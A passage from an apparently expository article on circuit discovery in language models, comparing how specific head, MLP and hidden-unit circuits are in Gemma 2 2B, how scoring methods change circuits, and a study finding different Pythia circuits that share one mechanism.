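| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
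| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but barely specific to their task. Circuits of hidden units were much more specific, but most units selected for one example recurred too rarely to belong to the task's circuit. Both patterns had exceptions. Components found only in the addition circuit mattered mainly for addition, and removing the hidden-unit circuit for the indirect-object task had no effect on that task.

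The size of the components explains some of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks), and EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks. If all 23 components in the top 10% were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them. Two tasks can use different hidden units in the same MLP block, so a shared block doesn't mean that they use the same computation.

The circuits also differed greatly depending on the scoring method. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An analyst comparing circuits from different studies could easily mistake a difference caused by the scoring method for a difference in mechanism.

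In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different structures can also do the same job. They had five Pythia models copy token sequences, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. Automated searches produced 75 circuits, and those for rare and common tokens looked different. But links found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

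Repeating the search with the same group of tokens also produced different circuits. When several links can do the same job, a search may keep one and discard the rest almost arbitrarily. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

This was visible only when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the exact links the search had selected. Many studies keep every outgoing link from each selected component, including links the search rejected. Doing so raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can pass such a test because of connections missing from the published diagram.

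As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference, so they can distinguish clearly separate mechanisms. They were not designed to find differences between token positions or between features within a component.
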